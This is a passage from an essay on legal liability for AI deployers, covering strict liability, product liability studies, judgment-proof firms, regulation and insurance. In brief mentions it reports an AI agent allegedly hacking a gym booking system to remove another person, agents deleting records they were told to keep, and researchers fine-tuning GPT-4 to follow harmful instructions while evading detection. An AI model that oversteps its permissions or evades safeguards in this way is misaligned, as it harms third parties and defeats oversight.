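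Shavell would keep the requirement that the activity be dangerous. If reasonable care removes nearly all the risk, strict liability can prevent little further harm. A letting agency's chatbot that only answers questions about rubbish collection probably wouldn't meet this requirement. The small firm's agent is more dangerous, because a third of the original risk remains after the firm's precautions. The Restatement's rule still wouldn't cover most of the agent's failures, such as a leaked customer list, because they don't cause physical harm. A legislature that wanted strict liability for such agents would have to write its own rule.

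Some of Ramakrishnan's objections are weaker for deployers. A developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, but the small firm knows exactly which records its agent can change. Ramakrishnan also notes that courts generally refuse to apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users, and deployers are users. If a university carelessly fine-tunes a model for diagnosing rare diseases, Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable and doubts that the developer should pay too.

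Deployers also decide where to use a model, and strict liability is supposed to improve that decision. Making developers strictly liable could discourage risky uses by raising the price of their models, just as it raises taxi fares in Shavell's example. But if a developer charges everyone the same price, the increase would discourage a florist as much as a hospital. When a firm downloads an open-weight model for free, the developer may have no price to raise. In those cases, the firm has a financial reason to turn down the $30,000 job only if it is liable itself.

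*Just Strict Liability* argues for the same rule on grounds of fairness. It holds that if people hand work involving care for others to a machine that can't perceive or respond as a human would, they should pay for the resulting harm, even if handing it over was reasonable. This could cover a letting agency that replaces its staff with a chatbot. But when human staff make mistakes, the agency normally pays only if they were careless. It's not obvious why the agency should owe more after switching to a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes.

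The economic argument for strict liability assumes that the firm can estimate the harm its agent might do. A two-person firm that wrongly thinks the risk is zero will accept the $30,000 job under any rule. Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, asks whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all these risks, and suggests that AI companies and their customers could divide them by contract. Such contracts could also compensate outsiders, who would have no say in the terms. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, responds to fellow law scholar Kevin Frazier's related worry that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

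Strict liability for every user would also apply to private individuals. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. A lawsuit over one missed class would cost far more than the class. A legislature could limit strict liability to businesses whose agents can delete or disclose other people's data. The man in Australia and the letting agency with the simple chatbot would then still be liable only for negligence. The small firm would have to charge its new client at least $10,000 more or turn the job down.

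## Predicting side effects from product liability evidence

Making the small firm pay for its failures may also change what others do, including the developer whose model it uses and the client who decides whether to keep a backup. AI lawsuits are too new to provide evidence of these reactions, but researchers have studied similar reactions to product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective goods. Most of these studies concern manufacturers or their suppliers, so they are most useful for predicting what happens if lawmakers impose liability on developers or remove it.

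### Pilots who lost the right to sue

Before 1994, people hurt in a small plane crash could sue the manufacturer no matter how old the plane was. Cessna and Piper had both been building planes since 1927, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. In 1994, the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended manufacturers' liability for small planes once they were 18 years old. About 65% of the fleet was already older than that.

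In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the cut-off to test for moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. When liability moves from makers to users, both usually change how careful they are, so it is hard to tell whose change affected accidents. But Cessna could not redesign a plane it had sold 18 years earlier. If accidents became rarer once planes passed the cut-off, it was most likely because owners and pilots were behaving differently.

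Helland and Tabarrok compared planes on either side of the 18-year cutoff, before and after the law, allowing for each plane's model, age and year of construction. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reports that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% when manufacturers' liability ended. Their 2008 working paper estimated a drop of about 11%, and almost the same drop among planes that turned 18 in later years. The drop disappeared when they reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, so it probably wasn't just an effect of planes reaching 18.

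Accident files show whether a pilot wore a seat belt or filed a flight plan, but only for planes that had accidents, and careful pilots presumably have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should happen to careful and careless pilots about equally often. The last two rows of the table come from those accidents. All figures are from the working paper.

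| What owners and pilots did | Estimated change after liability ended |
|---|---|
| Share of planes in active use | Down about 5% |
| Total hours flown | Down, but not clearly |
| Hours flown at night | Down 67%, from a small base |
| Planes inspected in the past year | Up 14.5% |
| Share of recorded precautions taken | Up about 10% |

The right to sue mattered surprisingly much, given that a pilot who skips an inspection risks dying. Helland and Tabarrok expected the law to reduce serious accidents less than minor ones for this reason. In their working paper, only minor accidents fell, and by nearly 100%, which they thought was too much. Yet they also estimated that the law would prevent about 58 deaths a year, which assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. The published version also found a decline in major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure. Pilots seem to have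 become more careful, but the number of lives saved is much less certain.

The same reasoning applies to a deployer whose agent can damage its own records. Suppose the small firm owns the $2 million of records in the running example. Its $20,000 precautions prevent $40,000 of expected loss. If the developer has to reimburse a share s of any loss, the precautions save the firm only

(1 − s) × $40,000,

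so they are worth buying only if s is below one half. The developer, meanwhile, benefits from its own precautions only in proportion to s. Helland and Tabarrok use a similar model to show that splitting the loss leaves both sides with too little reason to take care.

Shielding the developer from liability makes the deploying firm more careful with strangers' records only if those strangers can collect damages from the firm. This condition didn't matter for the pilots, because a crash harmed them and their planes. If a law shielded developers but victims couldn't collect from small deployers, it would weaken developers' incentive to be careful without strengthening that of the deployers.

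Liability can also affect accidents by changing what people buy. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that liability expenses in the small aircraft industry rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributed a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this rise. The fleet grew older, which they estimated raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often. These estimates depend on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability, and the high interest rates of the early 1980s probably also reduced sales.

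### Why DuPont stopped selling to implant makers

Heavy liability can also cut off supply. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its product. Then surgeons began to find that the implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses.

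DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the jaw implants was a few thousand dollars. If that revenue was $3,000, DuPont had supplied material for 60,000 implants and spent about $670 per implant on its defense.

A supplier in this position could try charging more. In Galasso and Luo's model, it sells to implant makers and to a much larger group of other customers, and each unit that goes into an implant adds an expected liability cost, l. If no implant maker would pay more than 1 for a unit and l is greater than 1, the supplier can't recover that cost and leaves the implant market. In practice, it might leave even if l were below 1. Suppliers often sold through wholesalers, which made it hard to charge implant makers a special price. Individual contracts would have been expensive to write, and the two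 sides would have had to agree on how risky each device was. Suppliers had little reason to go to this trouble, because the implant market was worth only 0.005% of polymer revenue from other industries.

In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers. It gave makers of permanent implants about a year to find another supplier. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had stopped supplying them in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

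This hurt companies whose devices had nothing wrong with them. Galasso and Luo counted American patents in about 2,700 narrow categories of medical technology from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where most of the lawsuits had been. After 1990, patenting of other implants fell by 36% relative to the rest of medical technology. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants fell by about half on their preferred estimate. A loss of confidence among patients seems unlikely to explain this pattern, because implant operations showed no clear drop and foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily, cut their patenting much less. Polymer research didn't decline, even at DuPont.

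Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year at least, without fully subtracting the injuries some of them might have caused.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they had no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and the material was not defective. Implant patenting recovered over four or five years, though by then companies had also looked for substitute materials and offered suppliers better protection by contract. DuPont had been winning its trials under the old rules, so the exemption probably helped suppliers mainly by letting them get cases dismissed early.

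Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where large companies sell a general-purpose input to many small firms that may go bankrupt, and the harm is hard to predict. DuPont could stop selling to implant makers with little effect on its total sales. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses can't give them all up, but it could still drop the small and risky ones. If lawsuits over medical advice led a developer to ban medical uses, even medical practices that check every answer would lose access.

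Suing the device makers themselves seems to do less widespread damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of leading medical device firms by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits led to fewer new products in the categories concerned, even from firms that had not been sued. But the decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not slow their patenting. By analogy, suing one careless deployer should disrupt AI much less than suing a developer that thousands of deployers rely on.

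### When liability encourages research

The implant episode was unusual. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. According to Galasso and Luo's summary, companies that expected higher liability insurance costs generally did more research relative to their size, and the pattern reversed only where those costs were very high. The link was mainly with research into products, not manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were designing safer goods. But causation could run the other way, since a company that launches many untested products is likely to have both a large research budget and expensive insurance.

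Galasso and Luo explain why liability might encourage research. Suppose an old product earns bₒ and injures someone with probability rₒ, while a new one would earn bₙ and injure someone with probability rₙ. If each injury costs the company H in expected liability, the gain from switching is

(bₙ − bₒ) + (rₒ − rₙ) × H.

A higher H makes a safer product more attractive and a riskier one less attractive. If a new agent would cut the yearly chance of failure from 3% to 1%, and each failure costs the deployer $1 million in liability, then liability adds $20,000 a year to what the deployer would pay for the agent. If the agent instead raised the chance from 1% to 3%, liability would reduce that amount by $20,000 a year.

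This assumes that courts treat old and new risks alike. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that a bias against novel risks would hold back new products, even ones that are safer overall. For example, an AI note-taker might miss fewer allergies than a tired doctor but occasionally invent one. A patient harmed by an invented allergy could sue, but nobody would notice the omissions the note-taker had prevented.

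In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied accidental deaths, excluding road accidents, as American states limited lawsuits in various ways between 1981 and 2000. Overall, they linked the limits to an estimated 24,000 fewer deaths over the period. However, one type of reform, which reduces an award by what the victim has already received from insurance, was associated with more deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people who expected less compensation took more care.

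State death totals can't show which of these explanations is right, and Helland and Tabarrok regard the study as only an indirect test of moral hazard. The study's results also seem to conflict with Zabinski and Black's finding that preventable harm in hospitals rose after states capped damages, though they could both be true if caps made hospitals more dangerous and other places safer.

### Whether customers and regulators already do the job

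These side effects might be worth accepting if liability made products much safer. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that it does for widely sold goods such as cars and medicines. They argue that liability should be credited only with the safety it adds, because a carmaker with a dangerous model loses customers and has to satisfy safety regulators whether or not anyone sues. They report that studies of several widely sold products found no measurable gain in safety from liability for any of them. Insurance already covers many victims' losses. For every dollar that victims receive through liability, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

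Costs on that scale could cancel the net benefit of the precautions in the running example, which is $20,000 a year. Suppose the firm takes them only because of strict liability, every remaining failure leads to a claim, and legal expenses equal the compensation. With a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million failure, those expenses average $20,000 a year, equal to the whole benefit. If the firm would have taken the precautions anyway to keep its clients, the lawsuits would add the same expense without making it more careful.

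Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this is far too little evidence for abolishing products liability law. They describe the evidence as largely anecdotes about products whose sales fell after injuries, along with inconclusive studies of whether strict liability deters better than negligence. Such studies can't show that having no liability would be just as safe. They add that the argument would abolish even ordinary negligence claims against makers of widely sold products, and that it relies too much on markets and regulators. The argument also leaves out the principle that people wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker to account.

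In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) stood by their skepticism. Goldberg and Zipursky seem right that failing to detect a benefit is a weak reason to abolish liability, as with the null results from malpractice. But they concede that product liability is expensive and somewhat unpredictable, and Polinsky and Shavell's original article did not call for immediate changes to the law.

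The dispute matters less for many AI deployers, because Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers. Their examples are fishermen harmed by an oil spill and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. These people aren't the company's customers, so it doesn't lose their business by hurting them. Similarly, the people whose details are in the client's records aren't the small firm's customers. Polinsky and Shavell also think liability is more likely to be worthwhile for products that aren't widely sold, since market forces and regulation usually do less to make them safe. That reasoning also applies to a small firm with a handful of clients.

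Customers can sometimes force a quick repair, as PocketOS, a paying customer of Railway, did long before any court could have ruled. But the drivers whose bookings PocketOS stored were not Railway's customers, so they could not pressure it by threatening to leave.

### Copies that nobody can recall

As with an old plane, making the developer of an open-weight model liable won't make a copy that a firm has already downloaded any safer, because the developer can't repair it. The deployer can still test it, restrict what it can do or stop using it. Ending the developer's liability for old copies might therefore make deployers more careful, provided they had to pay for the harm themselves.

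But the 1994 law left manufacturers liable for a plane's first 18 years, long enough to give them good reason to build it well. Few firms are likely to use the same AI model for 18 years, and if liability ended after a few months, developers would have much less reason to test their models before release. American aircraft owners must also register their planes and have them inspected, while nobody has a complete list of who holds copies of an open-weight model.

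Withdrawing supply would also work differently. When DuPont stopped selling to implant makers, they eventually ran out of its polymer. If a developer stopped releasing open-weight models because of lawsuits, the existing copies would stay in use. A careless firm could keep using the old model, and a careful medical practice would not get an improved one. The result would look more like the ageing fleet Nelson and Drews describe than like the implant shortage.

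Developers that give their models away may also be quicker to stop releasing them. DuPont earned five cents an implant, but a free download earns nothing directly. In Galasso and Luo's economic model, any expected liability would therefore drive the developer out, unless the release had other benefits, such as attracting customers for its paid services. Deployers could still download models from foreign developers that American courts can't easily reach.

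Exempting suppliers from liability, as Congress did for implants, might suit a developer whose model someone else has fine-tuned for a use the developer didn't know about. It is less suitable when the model itself misbehaves. DuPont didn't decide how a jaw implant worked, but a developer's training strongly influences whether an agent deletes things its user told it to leave alone.

The exemption for implant suppliers also left patients worse off when the implant maker couldn't pay. People with Vitek implants had sued DuPont because Vitek was bankrupt. After 1998, patients in that situation had little chance of collecting from a supplier, and by 2016 suppliers had won all five cases that tested the exemption. If a legislature shielded developers in the same way, people harmed by the small firm's agent could collect only what the firm itself could pay, and it may not have $2 million.

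## Reaching deployers who cannot pay

A firm with $300,000 can lose only $300,000, whatever a court orders it to pay. If its agent destroys $2 million worth of records, the victims bear most of the loss. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Under limited liability, a company's owners normally risk only the money they have put into it. The owner might have a house and a pension, but the victims usually couldn't claim either.

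Economists' formal work on this problem began with Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In one of Shavell's examples, a power company with $100 million ignores any loss beyond that amount, so it builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spends too little on running it safely.

### How much a firm must have at stake

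Suppose the small firm has assets of A, which is less than $2 million, and always has to pay when it is liable. Suppose also that spending money on precautions doesn't reduce what victims could collect. Each failure for which the firm is liable then costs it A. Under strict liability, it takes the precautions if

3% × A > $20,000 + 1% × A,

so it needs assets of more than $1 million. Under negligence, the precautions free it from liability altogether, so the condition is

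3% × A > $20,000,

and about $667,000 is enough.

| Firm's assets | Yearly cost if it skips precautions | Yearly cost with precautions, strict liability | Yearly cost with precautions, negligence | When it takes care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $9,000 | $23,000 | $20,000 | Never |
| $800,000 | $24,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 | Only under negligence |
| $1.5 million | $45,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 | Under both rules |

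Raising the award from $2 million to $10 million doesn't change what a firm with only $300,000 pays, because it couldn't pay even $2 million. Punitive damages don't help either, so a reckless owner and a careless one whose firms each have $300,000 both expect to pay $9,000 a year.

The firm will also accept jobs it should refuse. If it takes the $30,000 job and skips the precautions, it keeps $21,000 a year on average, while its victims bear $51,000 a year in uncompensated losses.

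A lack of assets is a poor explanation for a firm's failure to take cheap precautions. Even a firm with $60,000 in assets would gain from paying $500 to switch off the agent's power to delete records, since this would save it an average of $600 a year.

According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability may produce more care than negligence if firms pay for precautions with money that victims could otherwise have claimed. A firm that expects to lose everything after a failure might as well spend some of it on safety. But the effect is tiny when failures are rare. In the running example, it lowers the assets needed under strict liability from $1 million to $990,000. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) add in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that a firm in this position would pay its spare cash to shareholders before victims could collect it.

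### Companies that arrange to have little

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two of its former employees. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), Kepone dust covered the factory floor, fumes sometimes stopped the traffic outside, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, so it never paid the fine.

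Shipping companies reacted similarly when Congress effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills in 1990. Some prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned one ship, so that they would lose only that ship if it spilled oil. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and bear the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, though much of that increase may have come before the law.

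In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this behaviour across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when companies' potential liability to sick workers rose sharply. They studied hazards that take years to cause disease, which gives a company time to close before anyone sues. More small firms entered the industries where workers were more often exposed to suspected carcinogens. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies were moving dangerous work into small ones.

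Small firms might appear even if no large company delegated work to them, so their arrival doesn't prove delegation. Van 't Veld and colleagues show that a small firm can sometimes undercut a large competitor simply because it won't have to pay for a disaster. Alberini and Austin found signs of delegation in data on toxic spills from 1987 to 1995. Another version of the study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous.

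The best evidence comes from a court decision that changed liability for some companies but not others. American law can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent could have controlled the subsidiary. Others held parents liable in fewer circumstances. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court set a narrow nationwide test that makes a parent liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

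*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, compared with those in regions where the narrow test already applied. Akey and Appel's 2020 working paper shows that these plants also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Their output did not increase. The effects were concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, which fits the theory, since a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

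An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, but other pollution laws still applied to these plants. A more recent study, which the Strategic Management Society describes in *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, links each extra layer of subsidiaries to 39% higher toxic emissions. That figure is weaker evidence that the layers cause pollution, because companies with dirty factories have more reason to add layers.

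### Who cannot pay for harm from AI

Even a single-ship company has a ship to lose, but an AI deployer may own little more than a laptop. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the cost of training the original model, and that those who modify models range from individuals and academics to multinational companies. A hobbyist can therefore do a lot of damage without first acquiring assets that victims could claim.

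A hobbyist without a company risks personal savings and, in some places, a home. The owner of a two-person firm may have less at stake, because limited liability protects the owner's assets outside the business. A wealthy company could get the same protection by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer could similarly set up a separate company to train a model on data that the developer cannot legally use itself.

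Anonymous and foreign users of open-weight models may have plenty of money, but victims can't identify them or the courts can't reach them. *Disappearing defendants versus judgment-proof injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2008) shows that escaping a lawsuit affects behaviour differently from being unable to pay. If victims win damages after only a fifth of failures, a larger award can in principle make up for the other four-fifths, unless it exceeds what the defendant owns.

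Many firms have both problems. If the small firm had exactly $2 million and victims won claims after only a fifth of its failures, it couldn't pay the $3.3 million award needed to make it take care under negligence. Activity logs could solve this by helping more victims win. But for a firm with $300,000, even perfect logs would raise the expected cost of skipping the precautions to only $9,000 a year.

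### Acting before anyone is hurt

Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* sets out when lawsuits work better than safety rules enforced in advance. Lawsuits have the advantage when firms know more than regulators about their own risks, and they usually cost less to administer because nobody has to sue unless something goes wrong. Rules work better if firms can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and many small deployers meet both conditions. Small deployers may also know less about their agents than a specialist regulator would, which would weaken the argument for lawsuits based on firms' better knowledge.

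An inspector can find missing precautions before a failure, so fines can be smaller and more frequent than awards of damages. Suppose the firm with $300,000 has a 10% chance of being inspected each year and would be fined $120,000 for skipping the precautions, which it could afford. The fine adds $12,000 a year to the $9,000 the firm already expects to pay, and under negligence the $21,000 total is just enough to make it take care. If an inspection costs $3,000, inspecting a tenth of such firms each year costs an average of $300 per firm, far less than the $20,000 net benefit of the precautions.

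Shavell points out in the 1986 article that safety rules don't stop firms from taking on too much risky work. Under strict liability, a firm with $300,000 that obeyed the rule would still accept the $30,000 job. It would spend $20,000 on precautions, expect to pay $3,000 in damages and keep $7,000, although the job leaves the world $10,000 worse off.

A legislature could instead ban firms with few assets from deploying risky agents. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm a firm might cause. Under strict liability, a firm with $1.9 million already takes the precautions and expects to pay $19,000 of the $20,000 in harm that remains each year. Banning this firm would prevent almost no bad decisions and could stop a useful deployment.

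Requiring firms to hold just over $1 million would exclude those that skip the precautions, but whether that is a good idea depends on the value of their work. The original job is worth nothing on balance if the firm runs it carelessly, so banning it loses nothing. If the job earned $75,000 a year, it would leave the world $15,000 better off even without precautions, and a ban would lose that benefit. An inspection that made the firm take care would be better than either a ban or careless operation. Firms could also show a regulator $1 million in the bank and pay it out to their owners the following week, so someone would have to keep checking. Laws of this kind usually let firms make up a shortfall with liability insurance.

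### Using other people's money and control

Courts can sometimes make a richer party pay. Employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes, and judges occasionally hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary. If the small firm belonged to a group with $5 million that had to pay for the firm's failures, the group would have a reason to insist on the precautions. Shavell finds that this works best when the richer party can see how careful the poorer one is. If it can't, it may charge more to cover the risk, which leaves the careless firm with less to lose.

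The richer party may also stop doing business with the poorer one, as DuPont did with implant makers. Before the 1990 oil spill law passed, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would cut back shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. If single-ship companies took over more of the trade as a result, victims could have had less money to claim. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, there may be no employer or parent company to sue.

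Another approach is to control access. A developer that hosts a closed model can check who its customers are, monitor what they do and cut them off, regardless of how much money they have. Williams and colleagues say many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models. The measures don't always work on closed models either. In one experiment Williams and colleagues cite, researchers used OpenAI's own service to train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, in a way designed to avoid detection.

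Whoever holds the data can still limit what an agent does to it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, protects customers whether or not the agent's owner can pay for the damage. The delay wouldn't prevent an agent from sending personal details to strangers, since nobody can undo that.

A licence gives the owner something to lose besides the firm's assets. Suppose a careless failure would cost the owner a personal licence worth $400,000 in future earnings. With the firm's $300,000, the owner would have $700,000 at stake, and the expected cost of skipping the precautions would be $21,000 a year. That is enough to make the owner take care under a negligence rule. The licence has to belong to the owner rather than the firm, or the owner could close the firm and start another. Licensing might suit people who run agents with access to medical or financial records, though it would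 be absurd to require it of every hobbyist.

### Too many deployers to inspect

All of these rules require someone to find the deployers. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. These figures are old and probably far too low. They also leave out most people who use a model without changing it.

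Inspecting a tenth of 100,000 deployers each year, at $3,000 a visit, would cost $30 million. That could be good value if they all resembled the small firm, but many run chatbots that could hardly hurt anyone. Williams and colleagues also expect some firms to ignore rules they can't afford to follow or don't expect to be enforced. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, while regulators watch for harm from modified models.

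Williams and colleagues suggest a narrow test if regulators later need to cover people who modify models. It would apply only to models whose developers are already regulated. It would cover anyone who knowingly or intentionally made a significant change to a model's safeguards, or who had other reasons to believe the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Those people would have to register and show that their version was safe enough.

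This keeps the number of inspections manageable, but it concentrates on people who know what they have done. A programmer who trains a model on leases and accidentally weakens its safeguards would escape the first part of the test, and perhaps the second. A regulator could catch that programmer by using facts that don't depend on what the deployer knows, such as whether the model can change or disclose other people's records. The test would then cover far more people, so a cheap requirement such as a standard permissions setting would be more realistic than a full safety assessment.

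### Why prison is mostly for people who knew

Prison can deter people who have no money to lose. For the owner of the firm with $300,000, taking the precautions under negligence costs $11,000 a year more than skipping them. Also punishing the owner after every careless failure would close that gap if the owner dreaded the punishment as much as losing $370,000. A few months in prison might be enough. If prosecutors convicted the owner after only one failure in ten, the punishment would have to seem as bad as losing $3.7 million.

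Shavell (1986) recognises that the fear of prison could deter people when damages don't, but notes that criminal punishment is costly for society. A fine only transfers money, whereas a prison sentence uses public money and takes away months of someone's life that nobody else gains.

Prison is easier to justify for people who know about the danger. They can respond to the threat when they decide whether to go ahead, and they are more likely to hide evidence, which makes damages less effective against them. Someone who has never noticed the danger can't weigh it against a prison sentence, although the threat might encourage them to ask for advice before they start. Courts also make mistakes about what reasonable care required, and deployers would probably react more defensively to the threat of prison than to damages. And if Alexander and Ferzan are right, people who didn't notice a risk don't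 deserve punishment at all. These reasons support the *Model Penal Code*'s usual requirement of at least recklessness.

The difference in deterrence between careless and reckless deployers is greatest among those with few assets. A reckless hobbyist with no savings may still fear prison, while a careless one has little to fear from either prison or damages. Imprisoning people for inattention would remove this difference but do serious harm.

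A formal order would be a cheaper way to reach the careless hobbyist. An inspector who found an untested agent with access to other people's records could order its owner to disconnect it until it passed a test. The owner would pay nothing for the original mistake. But anyone who ignored the order would do so knowingly, and a court could punish that without deciding how well they understood the agent.

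## Using insurance to make deployers careful

The firm with $300,000 could pay for a $2 million failure if an insurer had agreed to cover it. Its victims would then be compensated, but the firm might take less care because the insurer would bear the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) compares insurers that can observe their customers' precautions with insurers that can't. Those that can are able to charge careful customers less, which gives customers a reason to stay careful. The others have to charge everyone the same, so their customers have less reason to take precautions once they are insured.

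Under strict liability, the small firm's failures cost an average of $60,000 a year without precautions and $20,000 with them. Fair premiums for full cover are the same amounts, because a fair premium equals the claims the insurer expects to pay. The table adds the $20,000 cost of precautions where the firm takes them.

| Firm's position | Yearly cost if it skips precautions | Yearly cost if it takes them |
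|---|---|---|
| Insured, with a premium that depends on precautions | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Insured, with a flat premium of $60,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Uninsured, with $2 million in assets | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Uninsured, with $300,000 in assets | $9,000 | $23,000 |

If the premium depends on precautions, the insured firm faces the same costs as an uninsured firm that can pay for all the harm it causes. If the premium is flat, precautions only add to the firm's expenses. An insurer that charged everyone $20,000 would lose an average of $40,000 a year on this firm, so it has to assume that the firm will be careless.

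An insurer can also use a deductible, which leaves part of each loss with the firm. The precautions cost $20,000 and reduce the yearly chance of a failure by two percentage points, so with a flat premium the firm will pay for them only if it bears more than $1 million of each loss. Few small firms would want such a policy, but a deductible of just over $50,000 would be enough to make the firm spend $500 on switching off the agent's power to delete records.

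Experience rating, or basing a premium on the buyer's own record, works badly for a firm that rarely has a failure. If the record consists only of past claims, a clean one is weak evidence of care, because a firm that skips the precautions has a 74% chance of going ten years without a claim, compared with 90% for a firm that takes them. The insurer would do better to check the precautions directly. Even if an annual check added $3,000 to the premium, a careful firm would pay $43,000 in all, still much less than $60,000.

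However, an insurer sets premiums by the claims it expects to pay, and these can be much smaller than the harm. If victims win compensation after only a fifth of failures, the fair premium falls to $12,000 without precautions and $4,000 with them. The firm won't spend $20,000 on precautions to save $8,000 in premiums, and the insurer has no financial reason to require them. Insurance passes on only the liability that courts impose, so it can't replace activity logs or anything else that helps victims prove their claims.

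### Making poor firms buy cover

A firm with $300,000 won't buy full cover voluntarily, because it would pay at least $40,000 a year for cover and precautions to avoid an expected cost of $9,000. A legislature could make cover compulsory. If the premium depended on precautions, the firm would take them. It would also turn down the $30,000 job, which it would still accept under a safety rule alone.

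Insurance makes a firm careful only if the policy is large enough. The most a failure can cost the firm and its insurer together is the firm's assets plus its cover, and that total must exceed $1 million before the precautions are worth buying. A firm with $300,000 in assets therefore needs more than $700,000 of cover. A law requiring only $500,000 would leave it careless even if the insurer set the premium perfectly.

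Compulsory cover with a flat premium could make some firms less careful. Under strict liability, a firm with $1.5 million in assets takes the precautions when it is uninsured, but it would have no financial reason to take them if a flat-rate insurer paid its claims. The firm with $300,000 would skip them either way, but with insurance its victims would at least be compensated. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) describes the ideal outcome as one in which injurers and victims are protected from financial risk and injurers still take worthwhile precautions.

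### What insurers won't pay for

Insurance law already treats careless and wilful people differently. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act", but the insured's negligence doesn't excuse it from paying. Policies often contain their own exclusions. One homeowner's policy considered by the California Supreme Court excluded damage "either expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". An owner who deliberately used an agent to damage a competitor's records would therefore have to pay for the damage personally, while one who forgot to restrict the agent could claim on the policy.

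Insurance can usually cover recklessness. In *Office Depot, Inc. v. AIG Specialty Insurance Company* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling that section 533 prevented AIG from covering a claim that Office Depot had broken California's False Claims Act. The appeals court reasoned that a company can break that act through recklessness alone, while section 533 requires something worse. It added that the insurer has to prove that the section applies. The decision isn't binding precedent, but *California Corner*, a guide from the law firm Blank Rome, also says that reckless or grossly negligent conduct doesn't generally trigger the section. An insurer can still write a stricter exclusion into the policy, and the appeals court left the wording of AIG's exclusions for the trial judge to consider.

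So if the owner in the running example ignored the engineer's warning, a Californian insurer might still have to pay the $2 million in compensation. But according to Lewis Brisbois' *The Standards for & Insurability of Punitive Damages Awards*, many states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, because that would defeat the purpose of those damages. Many of those states make an exception for an employer that is liable only because of what an employee did. The exception could help a large company whose technical director ignored a warning without approval from superiors, but not an owner who ignored one personally.

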